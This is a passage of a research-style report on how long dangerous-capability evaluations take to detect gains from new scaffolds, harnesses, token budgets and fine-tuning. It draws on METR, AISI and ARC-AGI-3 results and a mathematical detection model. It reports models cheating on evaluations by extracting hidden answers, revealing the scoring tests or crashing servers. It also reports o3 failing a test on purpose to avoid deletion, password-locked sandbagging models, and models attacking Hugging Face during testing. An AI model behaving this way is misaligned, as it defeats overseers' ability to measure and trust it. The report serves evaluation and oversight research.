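Claude Code was in use outside Anthropic by 14 March 2025, when Petrov and Volkov entered a copy in a hacking competition and it solved 19 of 20 challenges. METR first tried it in April, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and saw no major improvement over its own scaffolds. The lag between Claude Code's release and METR's first test was at least 18 days, because the product came out before the competition and April began 18 days after 14 March. METR's February 2026 comparison mentions the April experiment only in a footnote, so anyone who first learned of it there did so about ten months after METR's staff.

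During its main evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, METR tested the Codex scaffold and autocompaction, which automatically shortens the record of earlier work in long runs. Both seemed to do worse than METR's usual scaffold, although METR could not run them on exactly the same tasks. OpenAI also assured METR that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, but METR did not verify this. If the assurance was accurate, the lag was close to zero for the techniques OpenAI knew about. The assurance could not cover methods that others had developed privately.

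METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides a longer record, with the date each result went online. OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, according to its system card, and METR added the model's time horizon 15 days later, on 20 February. METR says an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, so this was close to its normal minimum. METR added Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, measured using ReAct, on 19 December 2025, but didn't publish the comparison with Claude Code until February 2026. People could have used the model in Claude Code throughout those weeks.

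The other case from 2026 is AISI's study of longer runs. It was published no earlier than March 2026, when the newest model it tested came out. The oldest model it tested came out in May 2025, so anyone willing to pay could have run that model on FrontierMath with ten million tokens at least nine months before these results appeared. Other people may have done so without publishing their results.

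None of the cases in the table depends on fine-tuning. The closest is the experiment with a $36 budget, in which researchers fine-tuned a 2024 model on its own successful runs and published the results in 2025. Those dates are too imprecise to give a useful estimate of the lag.

### Techniques left unused and techniques invented later

Meta's scores were too low from the day they appeared. Glazunov and Brand trace their design to published work that Meta's researchers could have used in April 2024, including papers from 2021 and 2022 on letting models reason in writing and one from 2023 on letting them interact with a program. If a score from before September 2024 is too low by later standards only because it did not include o1-preview, it was accurate when published, and no outside evaluator could have avoided the omission.

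The InterCode-CTF experiments help show how much each cause contributed. Palisade's researchers took their best agent, which had solved 81 exercises, and changed one component at a time. When GPT-4o wrote the plans instead of o1-preview, the agent solved 79. Without the feature that kept its replies in a fixed format, it solved 73. Both o1-preview and the formatting feature were newer than the benchmark's first evaluation in 2023. Evaluators could already have used ReAct, longer runs, repeated attempts and ordinary hacking programs at that time.

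The losses from removing single components do not add up to the total gain, because components can partly substitute for one another. GPT-4o was also new, but it had done worse than GPT-4 in the old scaffold, so the newer model alone cannot explain the rise. Existing techniques that earlier evaluators had not used probably caused most of it.

Most of the techniques in the table likewise existed when the models were first evaluated. Larger token budgets required no new technique, and Claude Code already existed when METR measured Opus 4.5 in ReAct. Only the reasoning training in o1-preview was clearly developed later. Evaluators can avoid delays over existing techniques by doing more elicitation before publishing, but when a technique is invented later, someone has to retest a model whose evaluation had seemed complete.

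### Why the known cases mislead

A case enters the record only after someone has run the better test. Suppose ten modifications become usable on the same day. Evaluators measure five after three months and still haven't measured the other five after two years. The known lags average three months, but the average over all ten is already at least 13.5 months and will keep rising until evaluators measure the other five.

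On 8 May 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models for which it had no time horizon, and it warned readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. These gaps are visible because the models are publicly known. No one can list all the scaffolds and fine-tuned models that their makers have kept private, and evaluations may take longest to catch up with those.

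Other cases make detection look faster than it is. Developers often measure an enhancement themselves and publish the result on the day they release it, so a count of all announced enhancements would include many lags of zero. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that developers published 1,302 of their 1,493 evaluation results, or 87%, when they released the model. The other 13% came later, including fairness results for GPT-3.5 that appeared a year and a half after its release. These evaluations cover topics such as fairness and environmental impact, so the percentages may differ for dangerous capabilities.

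A result published on release day may not describe the released model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that a model can change significantly in the last 20 business days before release. Outside evaluators who work during that period may be testing an earlier version.

The known cases probably also exaggerate how much a typical modification adds. A rise from 0.05 to 1.00 got its own publication, while METR's first test of Claude Code, which found no major improvement, was reported in a footnote. Petrov and Volkov's two examples of underestimated hacking ability, Naptime and InterCode-CTF, both involve 2024 models on short, artificial exercises. Palisade's researchers had set out to beat DeepMind's low result, as Naptime had beaten Meta's. Their success shows that a published evaluation can be badly wrong, but it is little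 evidence of how often that happens.

### The nearest systematic data

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured a related delay. They collected 11,628 records from PubMed, a database of medical literature, covering January 2023 to June 2026. For the 5,775 records that allowed it, they calculated the time between the release of the newest model family named in the study and the study's publication. The average rose from about four months at the start of 2023 to about eighteen months in the second quarter of 2026.

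Some of that increase was unavoidable, because discontinued models keep getting older. If researchers had kept studying the same mix of model families as in 2023, the average would have reached almost 33 months. They offset about 56% of this ageing by moving to newer models.

The median randomised trial evaluated a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this gap more to the choice of model than to the time that trials need for approval, recruitment and follow-up. Of the trials, 62% studied a model family that its developer no longer updated, against 16% of the preprints. Among studies of families still under development, trials used models about as recent as those in other research. However, only 22 trials studied such families, so this comparison could have missed a smaller effect of slow research.

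These figures measure the age of models, not how long evaluations take to detect modifications. A study published a month after a model's release would count as almost up to date, even if the researchers had tested the model without tools and with reasoning turned off.

Gringras and Salahshoor get closer to the question, because they also checked whether papers reported reasoning settings, tools and scaffolds. They found that the gap between the tested models and the best available one was growing by about four points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But they did not record when each tool or scaffold became usable, so nobody can calculate detection lags from their data. That would require a start date for each modification and a separate test date for each capability. The dataset would also have to include modifications that nobody has tested yet, with their lags marked as unfinished.

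## What determines the length of the lag?

Nobody can measure a typical detection lag directly until someone builds such a dataset, but a mathematical model can show which features of a set of tests lengthen the lag, and by how much. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a model of how well evaluators keep track of danger as AI systems improve. The model treats a new AI system and a modified old one the same way, since either can raise the level of danger that evaluators are trying to measure.

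### A mathematical model of missed capabilities

Suppose that every AI system has a true level of dangerous capability, which evaluators cannot observe directly. They have a range of tests, ordered by the severity of the capability each can detect. A system always tests negative for levels beyond its ability, but it may also test negative for levels within its ability, for example because the scaffold is poor or the token limit is low.

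Test sensitivity, r(y), is the rate at which tests reveal capability at level y. If sensitivity is 2, tests covering a band one-tenth of a level wide have about an 18% chance of revealing capability in that band. Evaluators report the highest level that any test revealed, which Bova and colleagues call ŷ.

For the reported level to be ŷ or lower, every test between ŷ and the system's true level, yₜ, must have missed. Multiplying the chances of a miss across all the narrow bands in between gives the probability of that outcome:

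F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from ŷ to yₜ

A level y is the highest one revealed if a test succeeds there and every test above it misses, so the probability density at y is r(y) × F(y). r(y) is therefore the slope of the natural logarithm of F(y). Integrating this slope up to the true level, where F equals 1, proves the formula.

In the paper's example, danger runs from 0 to 10, the threshold for action is 5, and capability rises by one level per time step. Bova and colleagues compare a strong set of tests with a weak one. With sensitivities of 2 and 0.5, which reproduce the figures they report, the strong tests have an 86% chance of having revealed that the system crossed the threshold one step after it does so, and the weak tests have a 39% chance.

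With constant sensitivity k, the average lag would be 1/k steps if the scale had no upper end, which is 0.5 steps for the strong tests and 2 for the weak tests. But the scale ends five steps after the crossing, so the weak tests miss exp(−0.5 × 5), or about 8%, of crossings. The average lag for the crossings they detect is about 1.5 steps.

Bova and colleagues then suppose the evaluators run out of resources for harder tests, so sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6. The probability of missing the crossing is now exp(−(2 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)), or about 9%, for the strong tests and exp(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)), or about 41%, for the weak ones.

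| Tests | Sensitivity up to level 6 | Sensitivity above level 6 | Crossings missed | Average lag of those detected, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong throughout | 2 | 2 | Under 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Weak throughout | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8% | About 1.5 |
| Strong, then almost none | 2 | 0.1 | 9% | Just under 0.5 |
| Weak, then almost none | 0.5 | 0.1 | 41% | 1.27 |

The weak tests' average lag is shorter after the cut, even though testing has become much worse, because crossings that evaluators would have noticed late now go unnoticed and drop out of the average. The record of real cases has the same defect, since it also leaves out crossings that nobody noticed.

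The lag also depends on where on the scale evaluators put their tests. If they swap the two sensitivities, testing lightly below level 6 and heavily above it, the strong tests almost always detect the crossing eventually but take about one step longer. They also give hardly any warning that the system is approaching the threshold. If the threshold lies in the lightly tested region, both sets of tests can miss more than 80% of crossings.

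A modification such as a new scaffold raises the system's true level of capability, yₜ. An evaluator without that scaffold has less sensitive tests, because the system fails tasks that it could do with the scaffold. Palisade's higher scores on InterCode-CTF can be read as a rise in sensitivity, since GPT-4o's weights did not change.

### What the model leaves out

The model represents all danger on one scale, but a real modification might improve an AI system's hacking without changing its knowledge of biology. Bova and colleagues note that the greatest risks may come from combinations of capabilities. They also assume no false positives, so that a successful test always reflects a real ability, but cheating can produce a success without the ability.

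The simulation of testing over several steps assumes that repeating a test on the same system gives the same result, so new information comes only from new tests or from existing tests that a more capable system can now pass. In evaluations with repeated attempts, however, a system may fail an exercise four times and solve it on the fifth. For these evaluations, the model underestimates how much can be learned from running the same tests again.

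Nobody has yet measured r(y) for a real set of evaluations. Bova and colleagues looked at published work by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and found no way to convert the percentages and average scores in that work into a detection rate. The lags in the example are therefore only illustrative, and a step has no fixed length in months. The example's comparisons are more reliable than its numbers because they depend mainly on where sensitivity is high and where it is low.

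### Sudden jumps and the interval between tests

This report adds two extensions of its own to the model, the first of which covers a sudden jump in capability. Suppose that the tests are strong up to level 6 and have a sensitivity of 0.1 above it, and that a new scaffold takes an AI system from level 4 to level 9 between two rounds of testing. In the next round, the evaluators have a 90% chance of discovering that the system has crossed the threshold at level 5, but only a 26% chance that at least one test above level 6 succeeds. In about three cases out of four, they will therefore report a level of 6 or lower, which is at least three levels too low.

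If the system had improved gradually, the same tests would have had an 86% chance of revealing the crossing by the time it reached level 6. The jump barely changes the chance of noticing, but it takes the system past the well-tested range before anyone can respond, and the evaluators' report then understates the problem.

Evaluators also have to forecast how difficult to make the next tests, and these forecasts go out of date quickly. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. AISI has since reported that recent systems exceeded its earlier trends.

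The second extension adds a testing schedule. If evaluators test every T months and a modification can appear at any time in between, the wait until the next round averages T/2 months and can be as long as T. With a round every six months, the average wait is three months and the longest is six. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, during the average wait and by 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, during the longest.

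| Testing interval | Average wait | Growth if doubling takes 8 months | Growth if doubling takes 4.7 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 2.8 times |
| 6 months | 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |
| 3 months | 1.5 months | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 month | 2 weeks | 1.0 times | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |

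The growth figures describe the best available AI systems, to which people will apply the modification before the next round of testing. They do not measure how much the modification itself adds. If the doubling time fell from 8 months to 4.7, an evaluator who had been testing every six months would have to test about every three and a half months to keep the growth between rounds the same.

The lag includes the wait for the next round of tests and the time it takes to run them. If a round misses the effect, the lag grows by another full interval between rounds. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment of developers, with detailed reports at least quarterly. Quarterly testing would cut the average wait to six weeks.

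For many modifications, no next evaluation round is scheduled. Almost every entry in METR's update log from March 2025 to May 2026 records the addition of a newly released model. If a scaffold appears a year after a model's release, METR has no set date for testing the two together, so the scaffold's effect on that model may stay unmeasured until someone decides to test it.

### How long evaluators have with the system

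Before a release, outside evaluators can work only for as long as the developer gives them access. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that testing of GPT-4 lasted six months, while testers of OpenAI's later o3 had only days.

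Evaluators who get three weeks or less of access usually can't design new tests, build a scaffold for the system or repeat failed runs. They can apply existing prompts and public benchmarks, which reveal the obvious capabilities. Short access saves time but makes testing less sensitive, probably most of all for the most dangerous capabilities, where evaluators most need new tasks. With two more weeks before release, they might find a capability that would otherwise go undetected until the next round of testing, months later.

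The terms of access can limit evaluators as much as the dates. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that some testers had days instead of the weeks they used to have. They often shared a single connection to the AI system, which limited how much each could use. In AISI's study of longer runs, scores on some tasks were still rising after tens of millions of tokens. A tester whose usage is capped far below that can't measure the effect, however well they understand it.

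Fine-tuning is even harder for outside evaluators to test. They usually have black-box access, which lets them send prompts and read the answers but not train the model on their own data. With this access, they cannot find out before release what capabilities a customer, or someone who stole the model, could add by fine-tuning it. This may be one reason the dated cases of detection include no clear example of fine-tuning.

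Some of the most informative studies don't fit into these windows. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien gives the example of uplift studies, which compare how well people carry out a harmful task with an AI system and with existing tools alone. These studies require human participants and a lot of time.

Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that evaluators get short windows and limited connections because the arrangement is voluntary and they have to stay on good terms with the companies. Since then, some developers have begun to let evaluators work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version of a model come too late to catch problems that arise during development. It cites the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out while OpenAI was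 still testing them.

Evaluators with continuous access can start work on a scaffold or fine-tuned version when a developer's staff first get it running, without waiting for a release. They still need enough people. Anthropic gave METR employee-level access for a team of six. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects such a team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

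### Building tasks and timing people

When suitable tasks already exist, running them is fairly quick. METR first tries an AI system on a small development set to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the system's ability. It then runs each task in a larger set six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs. These should take about a day, but METR often has to restart runs because infrastructure breaks or faulty tasks need repair. Staff then check whether the system had enough tokens and whether it cheated. These steps account for METR's usual minimum of one to two weeks.

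Making the tasks takes longer, especially when the result depends on a human baseline. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of its tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Failed attempts are excluded from the mean, but they also take up working hours. For a task that takes a person 40 hours, three successful attempts require at least 120 hours of skilled work. Even if three people work in parallel, the baseline takes at least a working week.

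Where METR has no reliable human completion times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks. This is faster than collecting new baselines but somewhat less accurate. New tasks cause most of the delay, since evaluators can reuse a finished baseline for every later modification. The delay becomes serious once the existing tasks are too easy for AI systems and evaluators need longer ones.

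Hard cyber tasks can also be expensive to create. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that someone had asked his company for a harder version of a popular benchmark, in which AI systems would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. He said he would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. For twenty tasks with a different flaw in each, that would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of building and checking the tasks.

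Bova and colleagues simulate what happens if competition leads developers to spend less and less on new tests. The early tests keep estimates accurate until AI systems pass the range those tests cover. Errors and lags then grow quickly. Bova and colleagues assume the fall in spending, so the simulation is not evidence that developers will behave this way. It does show that detection can remain good for some time after investment has dwindled.

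Bova and colleagues also consider how to divide a fixed budget between tests near the current estimate of AI capabilities and tests at the threshold. Evaluators who test only near the estimate can fall steadily further behind, because they use an estimate that is too low to choose the next tests. Testing only at the threshold gives little warning as AI systems approach it. They recommend spending on both and starting early, since a late start leaves less time to build tests and less information about where to aim them.

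### Cheating

Giving an AI system more tools also gives it more ways to get an answer without doing the task. If a score rises after an evaluator adds web search, the system may have become better at research, or it may have found a published solution. Someone has to read a record of the run to find out which.

Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), distinguish two kinds of cheating, solution contamination, in which the AI system gets hold of information that gives away the answer, and grader gaming, in which it exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring. They searched CAISI's old transcripts and found that at least 0.3% of the logs from Cybench contained successes due to cheating. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where AI systems have to exploit a particular known flaw, the share was at least 4.8%, because some of them crashed the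 server instead.

Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found far more cheating than CAISI did. They ran 22 models on 23 Cybench exercises of medium difficulty, using three versions of the instructions, and checked all 1,518 transcripts. When the instructions didn't forbid cheating, 78 of the 210 successful runs (37.1%) involved it. That is about 15% of all runs with those instructions, a measure closer to CAISI's. The agents had web search tools and weren't told not to look up solutions, which probably explains part of the remaining difference.

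The same experiment shows how hard it is to correct a score afterwards. Under the original instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 exercises, 8 of them without cheating. When the researchers added an instruction to solve the exercises legitimately, it passed 20, all without cheating. Counting its original cheated passes as failures would have put its success rate at 35%, although it could solve 87% of the exercises. GPT-5.4 went from 2 passes without cheating to 9. Each model attempted each exercise only once per set of instructions, so chance may account for some of the change, but a rise from 8 to 20 is too large to dismiss as chance.

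The correction was more accurate for some other models. With no rule against cheating, Grok 4.20 had two clean passes and three cheated ones. Under the strictest rule, it had one clean pass and still had three cheated ones. An evaluator can't tell in advance how accurate the correction will be for a given model, so they may need to rewrite the rules and rerun the whole test.

METR (2026) ran into this problem in June, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its interim submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to score it. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

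| Treatment of cheated runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, which is about a year and a half of progress if the figure doubles every four months. Leaving out the cheated runs did not help much, because METR then had no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It did conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, but it based this mainly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

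METR had tested the model and published the result, but the model's time horizon was still unknown. Similarly, if a new scaffold raises a score under one method of handling cheating but leaves it unchanged under another, the detection lag continues because no result yet shows the scaffold's effect.

Checking for cheating takes time even when the outcome is clear. AISI manually reviews transcripts for every capability evaluation it publishes, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* says this extra work slows results. Every model AISI tested for cheating attempted it. Asking the models afterwards could not replace reading the transcripts, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. At ten minutes per transcript, one reader would need more than four working weeks to review 1,000 runs.

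Evaluators now use AI systems to review runs for cheating, and people then check the runs that are flagged. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with AI reviewers that flag too much, combining the judgments of several, and giving them the intended solution to compare with what the agent did. Kouremetis and colleagues found that their AI reviewer overlooked cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the average run in their study had about 111. The longer runs that bring out more capability are therefore also the hardest to check. Kouremetis and colleagues added a program that searched for suspicious commands, and sent unresolved disagreements to a human.

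Clear rules reduce the work of dealing with cheating. In Kouremetis and colleagues' study, the share of runs with attempted cheating fell from 33.0% to 18.6% with a plain instruction and to 8.5% with a strict one that listed the forbidden actions. But a rule that forbids too much can hide a real ability. CAISI found that it had forbidden agents to look up any additional information about a software flaw, although human researchers would normally download the program's source code and inspect it.

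AI systems may also hide an ability deliberately. O'Brien describes a 2025 test by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which o3 found a note saying that high-scoring models would face deletion. It worked out the correct answers to a chemistry test, then failed it on purpose. Because the researchers had planted the note, the test shows that a model can do this, but not how often it happens in ordinary evaluations. If a model did hide an ability in an ordinary evaluation, testing more often would not shorten the lag, because each round would produce the same low score.

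## How do reference standards shorten the lag?

Much of the work of testing a modification is collecting results to compare it against. To find out what a new scaffold adds, evaluators need the model's score without it, on the same tasks and with the same token limit. They may also need to know how well people do, to judge whether the difference matters. Evaluators who already have these results, called reference standards, only need to run the model with the scaffold and subtract the old score from the new one. Doping laboratories use pure samples of banned substances in a similar way.

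If an institute wants to try a new scaffold on five models, stored scores reduce the number of evaluations it has to run from ten (five with the scaffold and five without) to five. A stored human baseline saves even more time, because timing people takes longer than running a model. Stored scores also remain usable after a developer has withdrawn the old model and nobody can test it again.

Evaluators who keep the result for every task, as well as the average, can detect smaller effects. Take two runs of 100 tasks each, with one attempt per task and a success rate near 50%. If the runs use unrelated tasks, chance alone can easily produce a difference of 14 percentage points. If they use the same tasks, the hard ones tend to stay hard, and that part of the variation cancels out:

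standard error of the difference = √(2 × 0.25 × (1 − ρ) / 100)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two runs' results on the same task. With ρ = 0.5, the 95% range for chance differences shrinks from about ±14 points to about ±10. If the two runs used unrelated tasks, evaluators would need 200 tasks per run for the same precision.

The subtraction works only if everything else stays the same, which takes some care with agents. In the part of the international exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Seah and colleagues tested two models in English and eight other languages, using one simple scaffold. Some of the public datasets used a language model to imitate the tools' replies. Because such replies vary from run to run, the teams wrote the tools by hand instead, so that the tools would not cause differences between, for example, the Hindi and French results.

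### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games, made by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and goal by acting. Scores depend on how many actions the AI system needs compared with people. Before the launch, about 500 members of the public played the games, and ARC Prize recorded the median number of actions among those who finished each level. ARC Prize paid at least $57,500 in fees for this baseline, at $115 a session, and can reuse it for every later model.

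The original harness was deliberately minimal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that ARC Prize wanted to measure the model's own intelligence, not that of people who build systems for a particular task. This distinction had mattered in tests with Duke University, where Claude Opus 4.6 in a hand-made harness scored 97.1% on an environment the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

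But the minimal harness also hid much of what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the model at 7.78%, dated 9 July 2026. Twenty days later, OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its staff had found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises old messages instead of deleting them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens.

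OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and Codex. If customers could also use them from 9 July, the detection lag on this benchmark was about 20 days. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted much of the criticism. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that companies would then use different settings, but thought this acceptable if they clearly reported the settings and cost.

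When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, ARC Prize published results for two harnesses on the same day. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness adds the developer's own context management, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six levels of reasoning effort on a non-public set of games.

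| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The lag for context management was therefore about zero for Astra on this benchmark, compared with 20 days for Sol. The human baseline also saved time, because ARC Prize could report at once that Astra, in the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, had used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The baseline leaves out players who did not finish a level, so it is somewhat stricter than an average person's performance.

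The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% differ by 37.2 points, but they come from different levels of reasoning effort. When the levels match, the gain ranges from 35.9 to 80.5 points. Two settings together produce this gain, and measuring each one's contribution would require further runs with only one switched on.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter harness to measure how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was artificial general intelligence, and pointed out that the games have fixed rules and a narrow format.

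Much of the criticism concerned how people used the numbers. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, objected that many reports had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. In the Standard harness, Astra scored about 55 points higher than Sol. The other 37 points of the 92-point difference came with the change of harness and reasoning level.

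Even that division is incomplete, because it lacks Sol's score on the same games in the Provider Adapter harness. With that fourth number, a reader could tell whether context management helps Astra more than it helped Sol. OpenAI's July test suggests that Sol gained 25 points, but the test used the public games, where a model's score can be quite different.

TNW also objects that an assembled system earned the 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. This distinction matters less for judging danger than for choosing between models because, as TNW acknowledges, any developer can call the features that the adapter uses, and an attacker would leave them on. The Standard score is the better measure of progress from one model to the next, and the Provider Adapter score is closer to what a determined user can get.

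A developer's own settings still don't cover the harnesses outsiders may build. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, and TNW reports that it later completed every level with a harness from Nvidia. It is hard to say whether the improvement would carry over to other tasks without knowing how much Nvidia tailored the harness to these games, and the Duke result is a reason for caution.

Running two reference conditions also costs more than running one. At list prices, the twelve Astra runs cost about $360,000 in total, and each exceeded ARC Prize's limit of $10,000 per run. ARC Prize runs each condition only once, so small differences are hard to interpret. In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning, but one run of each is not enough to tell how much of that difference is due to chance.

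The top scores with the Provider Adapter harness are also too high for a better scaffold to raise noticeably. By 17 November 2026, the ARC Prize list had six entries above 96%, including GPT-6.2 at 100%. The list gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, so readers who want to compare models under equal conditions have to look up which harness produced each score.

### How references go out of date

A benchmark's owner can restore some room for higher scores by adding harder tasks, but the old scores are then not directly comparable with new ones. METR did this in January 2026 with Time Horizon 1.1, a revision of the tasks and software behind its time horizons. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although only five of those 31 have a measured human time. METR also moved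 its runs from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to AISI's Inspect.

METR re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models that had one under the old version. Companies had withdrawn some of the others. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed substantial changes to the scaffold, and METR left out some models because they were far from the frontier when released. It had tested o1-preview and an early GPT-4 on the new tasks in the old software before those models were withdrawn. Runs like these link two versions of a test, but evaluators have to do them while the old model is still available.

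The same model can have very different time horizons under the two versions. GPT-5's rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while one GPT-4 model's fell 57%. An evaluator who tested GPT-5 in a new scaffold on the new tasks, and compared the result with the old 138 minutes, would credit the scaffold with a large improvement even if it had no effect. METR avoided this problem when it compared Claude Code with its own scaffolds, because it ran both on the same tasks.

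METR checked how much of the change came from the software by running five models on the old tasks in both systems. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. o3's time horizon on the old tasks was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect, a drop of 17%, but on the new tasks it was 116 and 119 minutes respectively. METR attributes most of the revisions to the new tasks and to chance, and the o3 figures fit that explanation. They also show that a routine software change can cause a difference as large as the effect of some modifications.

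Evaluators also use long-term trends as reference standards when deciding whether a result is surprising. Measured from 2023 onwards, METR's doubling time was 165 days under the old version and 131 under the new one. Over six months, the old trend predicts growth by a factor of 2.1 and the new one by a factor of 2.6. A result 22% above the old forecast might have prompted a search for an unrecognised improvement, but it matches the new forecast.

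All these comparisons depend on an accurate baseline. If a model performed below its ability when evaluators recorded the baseline, a later modification may seem to create an ability the model already had.

### Models whose abilities the testers know

Researchers can test whether a method detects hidden ability by trying it on models known to have some, called positive controls. They take a model that can do a task, train it to do badly, and see whether colleagues who don't know which models were altered can identify it. They usually use password-locking, which makes the model perform well only when the prompt contains a certain phrase. The researchers can then use the phrase to prove that the ability is still there.

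*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest of this kind at AISI. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that were benign. Each sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task with its password than without it. The benign models could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, but could not lose more than five points on any task. A blue team of the same size had to say which models were sandbagging, and on which tasks.

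The blue team also had a reference standard, a weaker model that it knew to be benign. In the first phase, it spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes, which are simple programs that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly classifying all three benign models as sandbaggers.

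The red team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, down to the probabilities it gave to possible words, so their answers looked like real failures. The benign models had odd habits, unrelated to sandbagging, that made them look suspicious. A trusted model for comparison does not help much under these conditions. The same kind of transcript reading and prompting had mostly worked in a practice round with simpler models.

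In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to sixteen worked examples from Claude Opus 4.1. Training on a single correct example from the evaluation restored the sandbaggers' full scores, and the blue team used this to find the sandbagger it had missed. But training sometimes raised the benign models' scores too, so after a total of 240 person-hours, or six weeks of one person's work, the team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

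The false accusations matter if an evaluator wants to know whether a model is deceptive, but measuring what it can do may not require settling that question. If one example raises the score, the higher score is closer to the model's real capability, whether the model had been sandbagging or had misunderstood what sort of answer the test required. Evaluators could therefore include a briefly fine-tuned version in the baseline and record both scores.

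This remedy has limits. Training on examples from a different evaluation failed against models that sandbagged only on selected tasks, so evaluators need a correct example from the task itself. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that such examples may be hard to produce for open-ended work, where perfect performance is difficult to demonstrate. Outside evaluators with black-box access can't train the model. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that underperforms for its own reasons may be harder to restore than one with a password.

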